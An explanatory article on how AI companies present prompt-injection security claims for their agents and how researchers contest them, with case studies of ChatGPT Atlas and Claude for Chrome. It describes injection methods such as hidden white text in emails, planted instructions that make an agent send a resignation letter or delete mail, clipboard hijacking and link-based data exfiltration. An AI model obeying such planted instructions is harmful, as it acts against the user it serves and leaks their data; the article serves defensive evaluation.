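# How AI labs communicate security claims about their agents, and how outside experts contest them

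## What a security claim about an AI agent says, and why it is hard to support

An AI agent takes actions on a user's behalf, such as browsing the web, running code or sending email, while an ordinary chatbot only writes answers. Companies that sell agents publish security claims, which are statements about how well their products resist attack or misuse. A customer deciding whether to give an agent access to an inbox has little else to go on. Outsiders test these claims, sometimes within days of a launch, and often disagree with the company about what the tests showed.

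The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading AI developers, treats an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. This covers chat assistants connected to other services, agents that navigate the open web and agents that write software. All of them have a language model at the centre. An ordinary program called the harness feeds the model text, reads its output and carries out any action the output calls for.

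*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with government agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. One weakness it describes is prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to make an agent serve them instead of the user by hiding instructions in material the agent reads.

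### How a prompt injection works

Suppose Dana asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's unread messages. One is from a stranger and advertises a garden club. Below the opening times, the stranger has added an instruction for any AI assistant to send the recipient's calendar for next week to the club. The instruction is in white letters on a white background, so Dana can't see it.

The harness joins the developer's standing instructions, Dana's request and the text of the emails into one sequence for the model. The model produces a likely continuation, usually a summary with a line about the garden club. Occasionally it produces a command to the calendar tool followed by a command to the mail tool, and the harness carries out both. Dana gets the summary either way and may never learn that the agent used the calendar.

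### Why the problem persists

The best-known official warning came on 8 December 2025 from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, compared prompt injection with an older problem that engineers learned to fix. Websites pass what visitors type to a database inside commands written in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection, the attacker types part of a command into a form, and the database runs it. To prevent this, engineers define the command first and send the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets that text as a command.

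That remedy needs a grammar that separates commands from data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that natural language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. A model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and only predicts the next one. David C therefore thinks it "very possible" that prompt injection will never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. The blog post describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies, meaning programs that an outsider can manipulate into misusing their privileges. It advises readers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and to consider not using a language model where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

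Developers wrap each stretch of text in tags that label it as the user's, the model's own reasoning, outside material from a tool and so on, and they train the model to give outside material no authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes, simple statistical tools that read a model's internal activations, to recognise which tag surrounded a piece of text. They then wrapped an entire conversation about gardening in the user's tags. In the small open model they studied most closely, style outweighed the label, and the probes still scored the passages that sounded like model reasoning as 85% reasoning and only 2% user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate was 2% where the probes measured the least confusion of this sort and 70% where they measured the most.

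Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) formalized the difficulty as a theorem in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. The theorem concerns guessing whether one of a model's internal states came from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally likely beforehand, the best possible guesser errs with probability ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of states. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9 the guesser is wrong one time in twenty, and the error is zero only when TV is 1.

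Some overlap is certain for single words, because "send" enters the model as the same string of numbers whoever wrote it. Pant and colleagues assume that the later states that govern an agent's actions also overlap. This assumption is plausible, but it is the point a critic would challenge. The theorem rules out a perfect defence inside the model, but it does not estimate how often attacks succeed, so it is compatible with a defence that fails very rarely. It does not apply to systems in which an outside mechanism decides which actions go through.

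OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks software vulnerabilities, puts prompt injection first for language-model applications. In June 2026, OWASP's Ariel Fogel called it an "unresolved problem", as Poireault reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026). OpenAI, itself a developer of AI agents, had admitted much the same in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025).

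### The lethal trifecta

If injected text will sometimes get through, the damage depends on what the agent can reach. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who regularly documents these attacks on his blog, warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally.

Dana's assistant has all three, since the calendar is private, the stranger's email is untrusted and the mail tool can send. Removing any one of them would stop this theft. If the assistant reads mail only from known contacts, it never reads the hidden sentence. If it can't access the calendar, it can't send it, and if it can write only to addresses Dana has approved, the garden club receives nothing. The Frontier Model Forum suggests similar restrictions for email agents and concedes that they make an agent less useful. David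 C repeats a rule of thumb from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

Willison lists attacks of this kind on more than a dozen products between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Claude's iOS app. He notes that the companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data left. But it is hard to identify every such route. Microsoft let its Copilot Cowork agent email the user's own inbox without asking. As Willison explained in May 2026, such a message could contain images that load from an outside server when the user opens it, and the request for an image could carry data out.

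The trifecta also covers only data theft. An agent that cannot send anything out can still follow a hidden instruction to delete a file or write a false summary.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

The user is the victim of a prompt injection but the attacker in a jailbreak, trying to get a model to do something its safeguards are meant to block, such as explaining how to make a weapon. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *The Attacker Moves Second*, where a jailbreak goes against the intent of the model's designer and a prompt injection goes against the intent of the user.

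In practice, people use the term "prompt injection" inconsistently. Willison coined it by analogy with SQL injection, and by March 2024 he was complaining that people said it when they meant jailbreaking (Willison, 2024). Developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss the whole subject, because they see a chatbot that says something embarrassing as the vendor's problem. The Frontier Model Forum uses "direct" prompt injection for malicious text that users type themselves and "indirect" for text planted in outside material.

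A reader who sees a low figure for "prompt injection" therefore has to find out which kind of attack the company measured. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, for example, failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks through chat, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), but attacks that arrived through tools and external content succeeded more often. Someone whose agent reads email from strangers needs the figure for attacks through external content.

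### Four kinds of claim and the evidence each needs

The 0.05% figure is a measured rate. Companies also make comparisons ("safer than manual review"), offer structural guarantees ("cannot reach other sites") and describe their efforts ("extensive red teaming"). A single announcement can include all of these, and evidence for one may not support another.

Most measured rates are attack success rates, the share of attack attempts or attack scenarios that succeed in a given test. They come from red teaming, in which company staff or outsiders test a system by attacking it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats such a rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, much as a survival rate in a drug trial is an estimate for patients outside the trial. That quantity is meaningful only if the tester has specified what counts as success, which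 population of attacks the sample represents, and what the attacker may know and do. The tester also needs a human or automated judge to decide which attacks succeeded, and the judge makes mistakes. Without these details, a percentage describes only the test that produced it and can't support conclusions about future attackers.

Even a perfect test score does not show that an agent will withstand future attacks. In June 2026 Willison reported on a public challenge by Fernando Irarrázaval, who invited people to email a test copy of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, and try to make it reveal a secret. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all of them failed. This would put the true success rate below about 1 in 2,000, with 95% confidence, if the attempts were a random sample of what future attackers will send, but they are not. Willison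 took the result as a sign that training against prompt injection works, but he still would not deploy an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage, since a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

A low attack success rate on a fixed test set is weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who can study it. Nasr and colleagues, a team with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are revised in response to the particular defence. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but most failed more than 90% of the time against the adaptive attacks. Two defences that mark or repeat trusted text let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones. The team tested each defence in isolation and gave itself generous computing power,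 so these rates do not carry over to a commercial product with several layers of protection. A single-attempt rate also understates the risk from an attacker who can try again.

A claim that one agent is more secure than another needs a well-supported rate for each, measured under the same conditions. In July 2026 Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet", a remark Willison reposted. To support that claim, Anthropic has to test the old and new models against the same attacks, with the same number of tries and the same judge. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that no one would accept a trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, yet red-teaming studies often make this kind of comparison. Comparisons with people are harder still, because the human rate depends on who the reviewers were and how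 bored they were when the dangerous request appeared. A product can also be more secure than its predecessor, or than a tired human, and still not be secure enough for the job.

Structural guarantees concern what an agent can do, whatever the model outputs. The usual tool is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses the agent can reach. The NCSC recommended sandboxing again in August 2026, along with human oversight and tight access controls, as Mascellino reported in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). CaMeL, a more elaborate design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, turns the user's request into code in a restricted language. An interpreter then tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces the security rules, as the Frontier Model Forum explains.

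Fixed rules of this kind give the same answer every time, but a classifier does not. It is a separate AI model that judges whether to block a request, output or action, and it has some probability of being wrong. A promise that relies on a classifier is therefore a claim about how often the classifier is right, even if the promise is worded as absolute.

To back a structural guarantee, a company has to describe the mechanism in enough detail for outsiders to look for a way around it, and finding one is enough to refute the guarantee. Claude's tool for reading web pages was supposed to open only addresses that the user had typed or that its companion search tool had returned, so that an attacker couldn't get Claude to leak data by writing it into a web address. But the tool also followed links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul used those links to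 extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed this path but paid no bounty, saying it had already found the flaw internally.

Companies commit more firmly to some security barriers than to others. A security boundary is a barrier the maker promises to enforce, so crossing it counts as a vulnerability the maker must fix. A company that describes a classifier as one extra layer of protection has promised less, and it can respond to a reported bypass by saying it never expected the layer to catch everything. OpenAI made a narrow promise when it released Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT in June 2026. The mode limits outbound network requests, but OpenAI's help page warns that injected text can still reach the model and affect its answers. Willison praised the design, and inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not protect robustly against a determined data thief.

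Claims about how much testing a company did are the hardest to contest, because a flaw found later doesn't disprove them. They are also weak evidence that the testing covered many kinds of attack. Zorz explained in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) that thousands of successful attacks may be one attack repeated. The article reported on research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. "Extensive red teaming" would be informative if the company also said how many distinct techniques the testers found, how skilled they were, what access they had and which of their attacks still worked at launch.

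### Where claims appear, and who contests them

Labs make their most visible claims in launch posts, which are written for buyers. The detail is usually in the system card, the document a lab publishes with a model or product to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Cherny conceded that the injection results for Opus 5 were "a bit buried" in its system card, where they start on page 73. Labs also update system cards after release. OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card in late June 2026 and added the 0.05% figure on 3 August.

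Other claims appear in documentation and help pages, where the caveats tend to be. When Google announced Gemini Spark, an agent that connects to Gmail, Calendar and Drive, Willison looked for its approach to prompt injection and found the best account in a post for business customers. Executives also comment on social media, where OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote that Lockdown Mode "is not meant for everyone". Staff make some claims in conversation first. Cat Wu of Anthropic described the safety of the company's coding agent on stage in July 2026, weeks before the company published its figures.

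The people who test these claims have interests of their own. Independent researchers such as Johann Rehberger build their reputations by finding flaws. Security firms do too, and they also have services to sell. One such firm, PromptArmor, reported in March 2026 that text hidden in a code repository could make Snowflake's Cortex agent run malware outside its sandbox. Rival companies benefit from any doubt about a competitor. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute have no product to promote, but they depend on the labs for early access to models. Journalists mostly rely on other people's tests.

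Many researchers follow coordinated disclosure, which means they report a flaw privately to the maker and publish after a fix or an agreed period. The practice suits bugs that a company can repair. Håkon Måløy told Microsoft that hidden instructions could spread from one Word document to the next through its Copilot assistant. Microsoft had 144 days to respond, but according to Willison, there was still no mitigation for the full class of attack when the finding became public in July 2026.

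## ChatGPT Atlas: a browser launched with its main risk admitted

On 21 October 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser for Mac computers with ChatGPT built in. Paying subscribers could turn on agent mode, in which ChatGPT clicks and types in the user's own browser. In OpenAI's example, a user planning a dinner party gives the agent a recipe, and the agent finds a grocery shop, fills the cart and orders delivery. The agent can do this because it works on websites where the user is already logged in. Anyone who hijacks it can therefore act on those sites as the user.

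OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), is mostly about features, but two paragraphs near the end deal with risk. OpenAI warned that instructions hidden in a webpage or email could lead the agent to steal data from logged-in sites, and that its safeguards "will not stop every attack". It also set fixed limits: the agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or access other apps on the computer. On certain sensitive sites, such as banking sites, the agent would pause to make sure the user was watching. Users could also run it logged out of their accounts.

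As evidence that the safeguards worked, OpenAI cited "thousands of hours" of red teaming and referred readers to a system card it had published three months earlier for a different product.

### What the system card measured

The earlier product, ChatGPT agent, worked in a remote browser rather than the one on the user's computer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports how often the model ignored malicious or irrelevant instructions in four tests. For three of the tests, it also gives scores for two versions of Operator, an older browsing agent.

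| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator (4o) | Operator (o3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text browser, synthetic examples | 99.5% | not given | not given |
| Visual browser, scenarios from red teaming | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Theft of data the agent must first fetch | 67% | 58% | 75% |

The test in the last row is closest to what a thief would want from a browser agent, and the attacks in it succeeded a third of the time. ChatGPT agent did worse than the o3 version of Operator on both data-theft tests. OpenAI did not report how many cases each test contained or how many tries an attacker got.

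These figures probably overstate the danger of the complete product. OpenAI cautioned that it had tested only the model, not the filters, confirmation requests and other protections around it. The tests were also challenge sets, so the one-third figure doesn't measure how often hostile webpages would have succeeded in ordinary use.

ChatGPT agent's system card covered Atlas only in part. Atlas inherited the agent and several safeguards, but it was the browser in which people kept their sessions open. With ChatGPT agent, a user had to log the remote browser into a site before an attacker could steal anything from it. OpenAI had also changed the agent to draw on the user's browsing context. The AI Agent Index, a survey hosted at MIT, found that only 4 of 30 agents had their own system cards. The four included ChatGPT agent but not Atlas, according to Particle.news' *MIT index finds AI agents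 proliferating with high autonomy*.

### The first demonstrations

On launch day, a researcher who goes by P1njc70r gave Atlas a Google Doc containing a sentence in barely legible grey. Asked to summarise the document, ChatGPT wrote "Trust No AI" instead. The Register, a technology news site, reproduced the result, as Tangermann reports in *OpenAI's New AI Browser Is Already Falling Victim to Prompt Injection Attacks*. The trick showed that hidden text could override a user's request in Atlas, but not that an attacker could steal anything. Johann Rehberger told The Register that OpenAI's guardrails made exploitation harder, but carefully written webpages could still make Atlas show an attacker's text or use its tools.

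Another user demonstrated an attack through the clipboard, which Nolan (2025) describes in *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*. When the agent clicked a button on a malicious page, the page silently replaced whatever the user had copied with a harmful link. A user who later pasted the link could end up on a fake login page. On 28 October, a week after the launch, OpenAI gave the agent its own clipboard, according to the release notes in *ChatGPT Atlas*. The notes do not mention the demonstration, but the change blocks this attack whatever the model does.

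Two security firms found different problems. One of them, NeuralTrust, disguised instructions as a web address, and Atlas treated them as a command typed by the user (The Hacker News, *ChatGPT Atlas Browser Can Be Tricked by Fake URLs*, 2025). Training a model to distrust webpages does not help, because Atlas treats the text as coming from the user.

LayerX, which sells browser security, found that a malicious site could use a person's logged-in ChatGPT session to plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory. LayerX wrote that the flaw affected ChatGPT users on any browser, though SC Media's *ChatGPT Atlas hit by tainted memories exploit* presents it as a flaw in Atlas. LayerX argued that Atlas users were more exposed because they were logged in by default. It also found that Atlas blocked only 5.8% of phishing attacks. That figure measures how well the browser protects people from fake websites,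 not whether its agent obeys hidden text.

Much of the early press coverage was about potential harm. George Chalhoub of University College London told Nolan that a hijacked agent could extract a user's emails, Facebook messages and passwords. Access to logged-in accounts would expose the emails and messages, but the claim about passwords is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's documentation, which states that agent mode cannot access saved passwords or autofill data. Chalhoub also complained that people import their passwords and history from Chrome without realising what they are sharing. When Nolan asked OpenAI for comment, the company referred her to a post by its security chief, Dane Stuckey.

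### Stuckey's post and Willison's reply

On launch day, Willison (2025) complained that the main defence seemed to be "expecting the user to carefully watch" the agent at all times. Stuckey gave more detail in a post on X on 22 October, writing that the long-term goal was for people to trust the agent as they would their "most competent, trustworthy, and security-aware colleague or friend". But Stuckey also wrote that prompt injection remained "a frontier, unsolved security problem" and that adversaries would put significant time and resources into exploiting it.

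Willison responded almost line by line in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025). He welcomed the admission of the risk but doubted the comparison between the agent and a friend. He would lend a friend his logged-in browser because the friend would face social consequences for abusing it, which software does not.

Stuckey described overlapping guardrails, training that rewarded the model for ignoring malicious instructions, and systems to detect attacks. Willison argued that such measures fall short because of the determined adversaries Stuckey himself had described. In application security, he wrote, "99% is a failing grade", because a motivated attacker will look for the remaining 1%. The risk grows with repeated attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or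 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. Real attempts are not independent. An attack that fails once may fail every time, but an attacker can also learn from failures and succeed more often than this calculation predicts.

The argument is weaker against attackers who plant one crude instruction on many pages and wait. A filter that stops 99% of those attempts prevents most of the harm, as a spam filter does. Willison made a similar point when he praised OpenAI's rapid-response systems. OpenAI can watch for new attacks across all its users, so a successful technique should work only briefly, though it would still harm its first victims.

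The two also differed over the controls Stuckey offered users. Willison called logged-out mode "very smart", since an agent can do little damage in accounts it can't access. Stuckey recommended logged-in mode for narrow tasks on "very trusted sites", such as adding ingredients to a shopping cart, and advised against broad requests to deal with one's email. Willison objected that leaving these security decisions to users puts an unfair burden on almost anyone.

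The last control was watch mode, which Stuckey said would pause the agent on a sensitive site if the user left the tab. Willison tried it on GitHub, where programmers store code, and on an online banking site, and both times Atlas kept working after he switched to another application. One informal trial does not prove that the feature was broken, and GitHub may not have been one of the "specific sensitive sites" for which OpenAI had promised it. The bank result is harder to explain, because the launch post gave financial institutions as its example of such sites. Users could not tell in advance when watch mode would protect them.

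Stuckey ended with an analogy to the computer viruses of the early 2000s, saying that everyone needed to learn responsible use. Willison replied that the average user never learned to avoid viruses. He said the most successful defence came from mobile platforms that tightly restrict what software can do.

### An attacker trained by reinforcement learning

Two months later, on 22 December, OpenAI described how it was looking for new attacks on Atlas. It had trained a language model to act as the attacker, using reinforcement learning, a method in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success.

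OpenAI's attacker writes a candidate injection and sends it to a simulator. The simulator runs the browser agent as if it had come across that text, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses the record to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times before settling on a final version. This gives it an advantage over outsiders, who never see the agent's reasoning. When the attacker finds a kind of attack that works, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it and uses the record to improve the monitoring around the model.

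In OpenAI's example, the attacker sends a user an email containing instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the planted email, follows the instructions and resigns on the user's behalf. After the update, the agent detected the injection and alerted the user, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Says Prompt Injection Is a Lasting Threat to AI Browsers*. OpenAI wrote that its attacker could steer agents through harmful tasks that took tens or even hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies that had not appeared in human red teaming or outside reports.

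An adaptive attacker like this is a much better test than a fixed list of attacks, but OpenAI published no results from it. The company did not report what share of attacks succeeded before and after the retraining, how many distinct kinds of attack the system found, how well the retrained agent resisted a fresh round of attacks, or whether it had become more likely to interrupt legitimate work. The resignation example shows only that the new model withstood an attack OpenAI already knew about.

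OpenAI could have given figures without helping attackers, and it has done so elsewhere. Its *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* discloses that an attack on ChatGPT reported by outside researchers in 2025 worked 50% of the time in testing when the user made one particular request.

Charlie Eriksen of the security firm Aikido doubted that red teaming could solve the basic problem. He said in Nolan's *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) that it catches obvious failures but does not change whose instructions the system will follow. OpenAI claimed only that it would reduce the risk and make attacks harder. That may well be true, but nobody outside the company could check it without attack success rates.

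### Lockdown Mode and what it implies about the defaults

OpenAI's next step relied less on the model's judgement. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (13 February 2026) announced an optional setting that switches off features an attacker could use to extract data. OpenAI first offered the setting to organisations, such as companies and schools, and began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June.

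Lockdown Mode restricts the third element of Willison's lethal trifecta, the ability to communicate externally. When it is on, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of webpages, so browsing no longer sends live requests that could contain stolen data. The setting also turns off deep research, file downloads, most images in answers and network access for code written in ChatGPT's Canvas editor.

According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, the setting does not change memory, file uploads or the network access of Codex, the company's coding agent. Connected apps also stay on in organisation-managed workspaces unless an administrator disables them. OpenAI does not guarantee that the setting will prevent every data leak.

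Lockdown Mode also disables agent mode, so it doesn't help people who want an agent to shop or handle email.

OpenAI's wording gives some support to Willison's inference that the default settings are not robust. The company wrote that some network features carry risks that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address. It attached "Elevated Risk" labels to certain features of ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex, and promised to remove each label once the safeguards were good enough. Some ways for data to leave therefore remained open by default, with a warning. This does not mean that data theft was common, and sandboxing, monitoring and checks on web addresses applied to all users.

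OpenAI also wrote that Lockdown Mode is "not necessary for most users" and named executives and security teams as the people who might need it. That makes sense for attacks aimed at chosen victims, but an instruction planted on a public webpage reaches any user's agent that visits the page. Whether ordinary users need the setting depends on how often such attacks get through the default protections, and OpenAI gave no figure for that in its announcement.

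### Candour or a shifted burden

The record can be read in OpenAI's favour. The company never claimed that Atlas stopped prompt injection. It acknowledged the risk in its launch post and help pages, as did its security chief, and it offered a simple way to limit the damage, which was to run the agent logged out. Someone planning a trip could have the agent search for flights this way and lose very little. For that kind of task, users could make an informed choice.

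For logged-in tasks, the main reason to have an agent in one's own browser, the critics have the better case. OpenAI asked users to pick trusted sites, word their requests narrowly, review confirmation requests and monitor the agent's activities. Picking trusted sites is difficult because even a trustworthy webmail site displays messages that any stranger can send. Monitoring is tedious, and a user who has to watch the agent throughout might as well do the task. Tangermann mentions an agent that took ten minutes to put three items in an Amazon cart and 16 minutes to find flights.

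Confirmation requests are more promising because they need the user's attention only at important moments. In the system card, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before 99.9% of high-stakes messages and all financial transactions in its tests. However, the tests checked whether the agent would make mistakes, not whether an attacker could persuade it to skip the request. OpenAI's written account of the resignation letter does not mention a confirmation request, although OpenAI gives sending email as an example of an action that should trigger one.

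Even careful users knew only that the agent could fail, not how often it did so in Atlas, because neither the launch post nor the December post gave a rate. Anthropic published attack rates for its own browser agent. OpenAI said in the system card that it withheld details of attacks to avoid giving attackers a roadmap. This is a good reason to keep the text of an attack secret, but attackers would learn very little from a success rate.

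### The end of Atlas, and later measurements

On 9 July 2026 OpenAI announced that Atlas would stop working on 9 August, less than ten months after its launch. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) links the decision to a new desktop "super app" and a wider effort to cut side projects. The part of the announcement quoted in MacTrast's *OpenAI Shutting Down Its ChatGPT Atlas Browser* thanks users for taking "a leap of faith on a new browser" and gives no security reason for the shutdown.

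OpenAI kept the browsing agent, moving it into the ChatGPT desktop app, and also pointed users to a Chrome extension. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* lists downloads and support for account logins among the desktop app's improvements. The agent in Atlas could not download files, and in October 2025 OpenAI had presented that limit as a safeguard.

OpenAI published better measurements in the same month as the shutdown notice. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a stronger automated attacker, trained against a group of defending models that improved alongside it. On a copy of an existing set of indirect prompt-injection scenarios, GPT‑Red found a working attack on GPT‑5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. It could also break nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT‑5.5. Earlier models were therefore still vulnerable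 to a better attacker after hardening, although OpenAI reported no test on the model that ran in Atlas. The results also show that a product that holds up well against human red teamers may still be easy for an automated attacker to break.

OpenAI then used GPT‑Red's attacks to train GPT‑5.6. The most capable version, Sol, resisted more than 97% of attacks on several tests involving browsing and developer tools. Across all of OpenAI's tests of indirect attacks, the average success rate against Sol was 3.77%, according to TechRepublic. That is about 75 times the 0.05% rate for direct attacks.

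The agent very likely became harder to hijack, but comparing 3.77% with the 33% of data-theft attacks that succeeded against ChatGPT agent a year earlier does not show by how much, because the tests used different attacks. TechRepublic also points out that the newer percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

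## Claude's browser agent: what published attack rates do and do not show

In August 2025, Anthropic opened a pilot of Claude for Chrome to 1,000 subscribers. The extension lets Claude read pages, click and fill in forms in the user's own browser. *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, the post that announced the agent, reports that attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. In one, an email that seemed to come from the user's employer said messages should be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and the unprotected agent deleted them without asking.

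Anthropic tested the agent in autonomous mode, where it carries out most actions without approval. By default, users had to approve purchases and other risky steps, so the 11.2% attack success rate probably overstated the danger to people who kept that setting. Willison (2025) nevertheless called it a "catastrophic failure rate". Anthropic did not think the extension was ready for wide release either, and wrote that it wanted to get the percentages "much closer to zero".

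### Why the figures do not form a trend

Anthropic has since published browser figures for a series of models. The table gives the share of attack attempts that succeeded. Extended thinking is a setting that has the model reason at length before it acts.

| Published | Model | Test | Extended thinking | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Pilot version | 123 cases, 29 scenarios | not given | 23.6% | 11.2% |
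| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Automated attacker, 100 tries per environment | off | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Automated attacker, 389 scenarios, 10 tries each | off | 0.49% | 0.08% |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Red-teamers' attacks, 129 environments, 10 tries each | on | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Red-teamers' attacks, 129 environments, 10 tries each | on | 3.70% | 0% |

Anthropic kept changing the test, so the attack rates measured without safeguards can't be read as a trend. Read that way, they would wrongly suggest that Claude became about 50 times harder to hijack by February 2026 and then about 60 times easier by May.

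For Opus 4.5, Anthropic used an automated attacker and had a smaller Claude model judge whether each attack had worked. For Opus 4.6, it cut the number of tries from 100 to 10 and had a program inside each test environment check the outcome. By Opus 4.8, the automated attacks almost never worked, so Anthropic brought in professional red-teamers, who developed new attacks on more complex websites.

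Only the last two rows can be compared directly. The results for Opus 4.8 without safeguards are identical in the two system cards, so Anthropic very likely reused both the environments and the attacks. The test is hard, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 shows a large improvement, with at least one successful attack in 11 of the 129 environments, down from 81 for Opus 4.8.

A newer model can be less robust than its predecessor. In tests of computer use, where the agent operates a graphical desktop, the same attacker succeeded on 0.46% of attempts against Opus 4.7 and 7.14% against its successor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic disclosed the decline in robustness and argued that Opus 4.8 struck a better balance because it was less likely to mistake harmless content for an attack.

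Boris Cherny called Opus 5 Anthropic's "least prompt injectable model yet". Opus 5 did best of all the models tested on an outside benchmark. On computer use without safeguards, however, it was only about level with the older Opus 4.7 (0.54% of attack attempts succeeded, against 0.46%), and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 did better in the browser (0.93%, against 3.70% for Opus 5) and in coding (0.31% against 0.56%). The system card more narrowly calls Opus 5 the most robust "Opus-class" model.

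Anthropic has since released newer models, including the two in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the Opus 5 figures describe the product as it stood in the summer of 2026. The contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that the system card for those two models also has a section on prompt injection.

### Safeguards that worked on the previous attacks

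These numbers are more useful for comparing how the same safeguards perform in different tests. In August 2025, the pilot's safeguards halved the overall attack success rate, and in a test of four browser-specific attack types they cut it from 35.7% to zero. In November, Anthropic tested those safeguards on Opus 4.5 against its automated attacker, which combined many techniques known to be effective. They lowered the success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%.

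Anthropic's improved safeguards brought that rate down to 1.4%. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a later test of the November safeguards against the professional red-teamers' attacks. Of the attacks that reached Opus 4.5, 17.6% succeeded without safeguards and 16.7% with them. Extended thinking was off in the November test and on in the later one, but that can't easily explain why the safeguards stopped four-fifths of otherwise successful attacks in the first test and only about one in twenty in the second.

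Something similar happened in computer use. No attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, even when the attacker had 200 tries at each scenario. Anthropic then asked Gray Swan, the security firm that supplied the attacker, for a stronger version. Against the same model, the new attacker succeeded on 28.0% of single attempts and, within 200 tries, in 78.6% of the scenarios.

Anthropic warns in its system cards that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security", citing work by Nasr and colleagues on adaptive attacks. That warning applies to Anthropic's own best result, the 0% in the table's last row, which was the basis for the headline of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The system card lists the browser test among those with adaptive attackers, and VentureBeat described an attacker that adapted in real time. But the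 red-teamers developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then transferred them to later models, so Opus 5 probably faced attacks that nobody had revised to beat it.

For Opus 4.8, Anthropic and Gray Swan held a one-week bug bounty in which expert red-teamers won prizes for attacks on several unnamed models. It covered 12 scenarios, four of them in the browser. Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when the model came out, so it had no results from a live contest at release.

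Anthropic's training method is another reason for caution. The company collects attacks that succeed against its current models and uses them to train later models and safeguards. It kept the 129 environments out of training, but Opus 5 may have learned from similar attacks. If so, its score would be less useful for predicting how it handles unfamiliar ones.

The sample is also fairly small. If the 1,290 attempts were independent, zero successes would put the true rate below about 0.23% with 95% confidence. But the ten attempts in each environment have a lot in common. If each environment counts as one trial, zero out of 129 is compatible, at the same confidence level, with attacks succeeding in up to 2.3% of such environments. Both bounds assume that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test.

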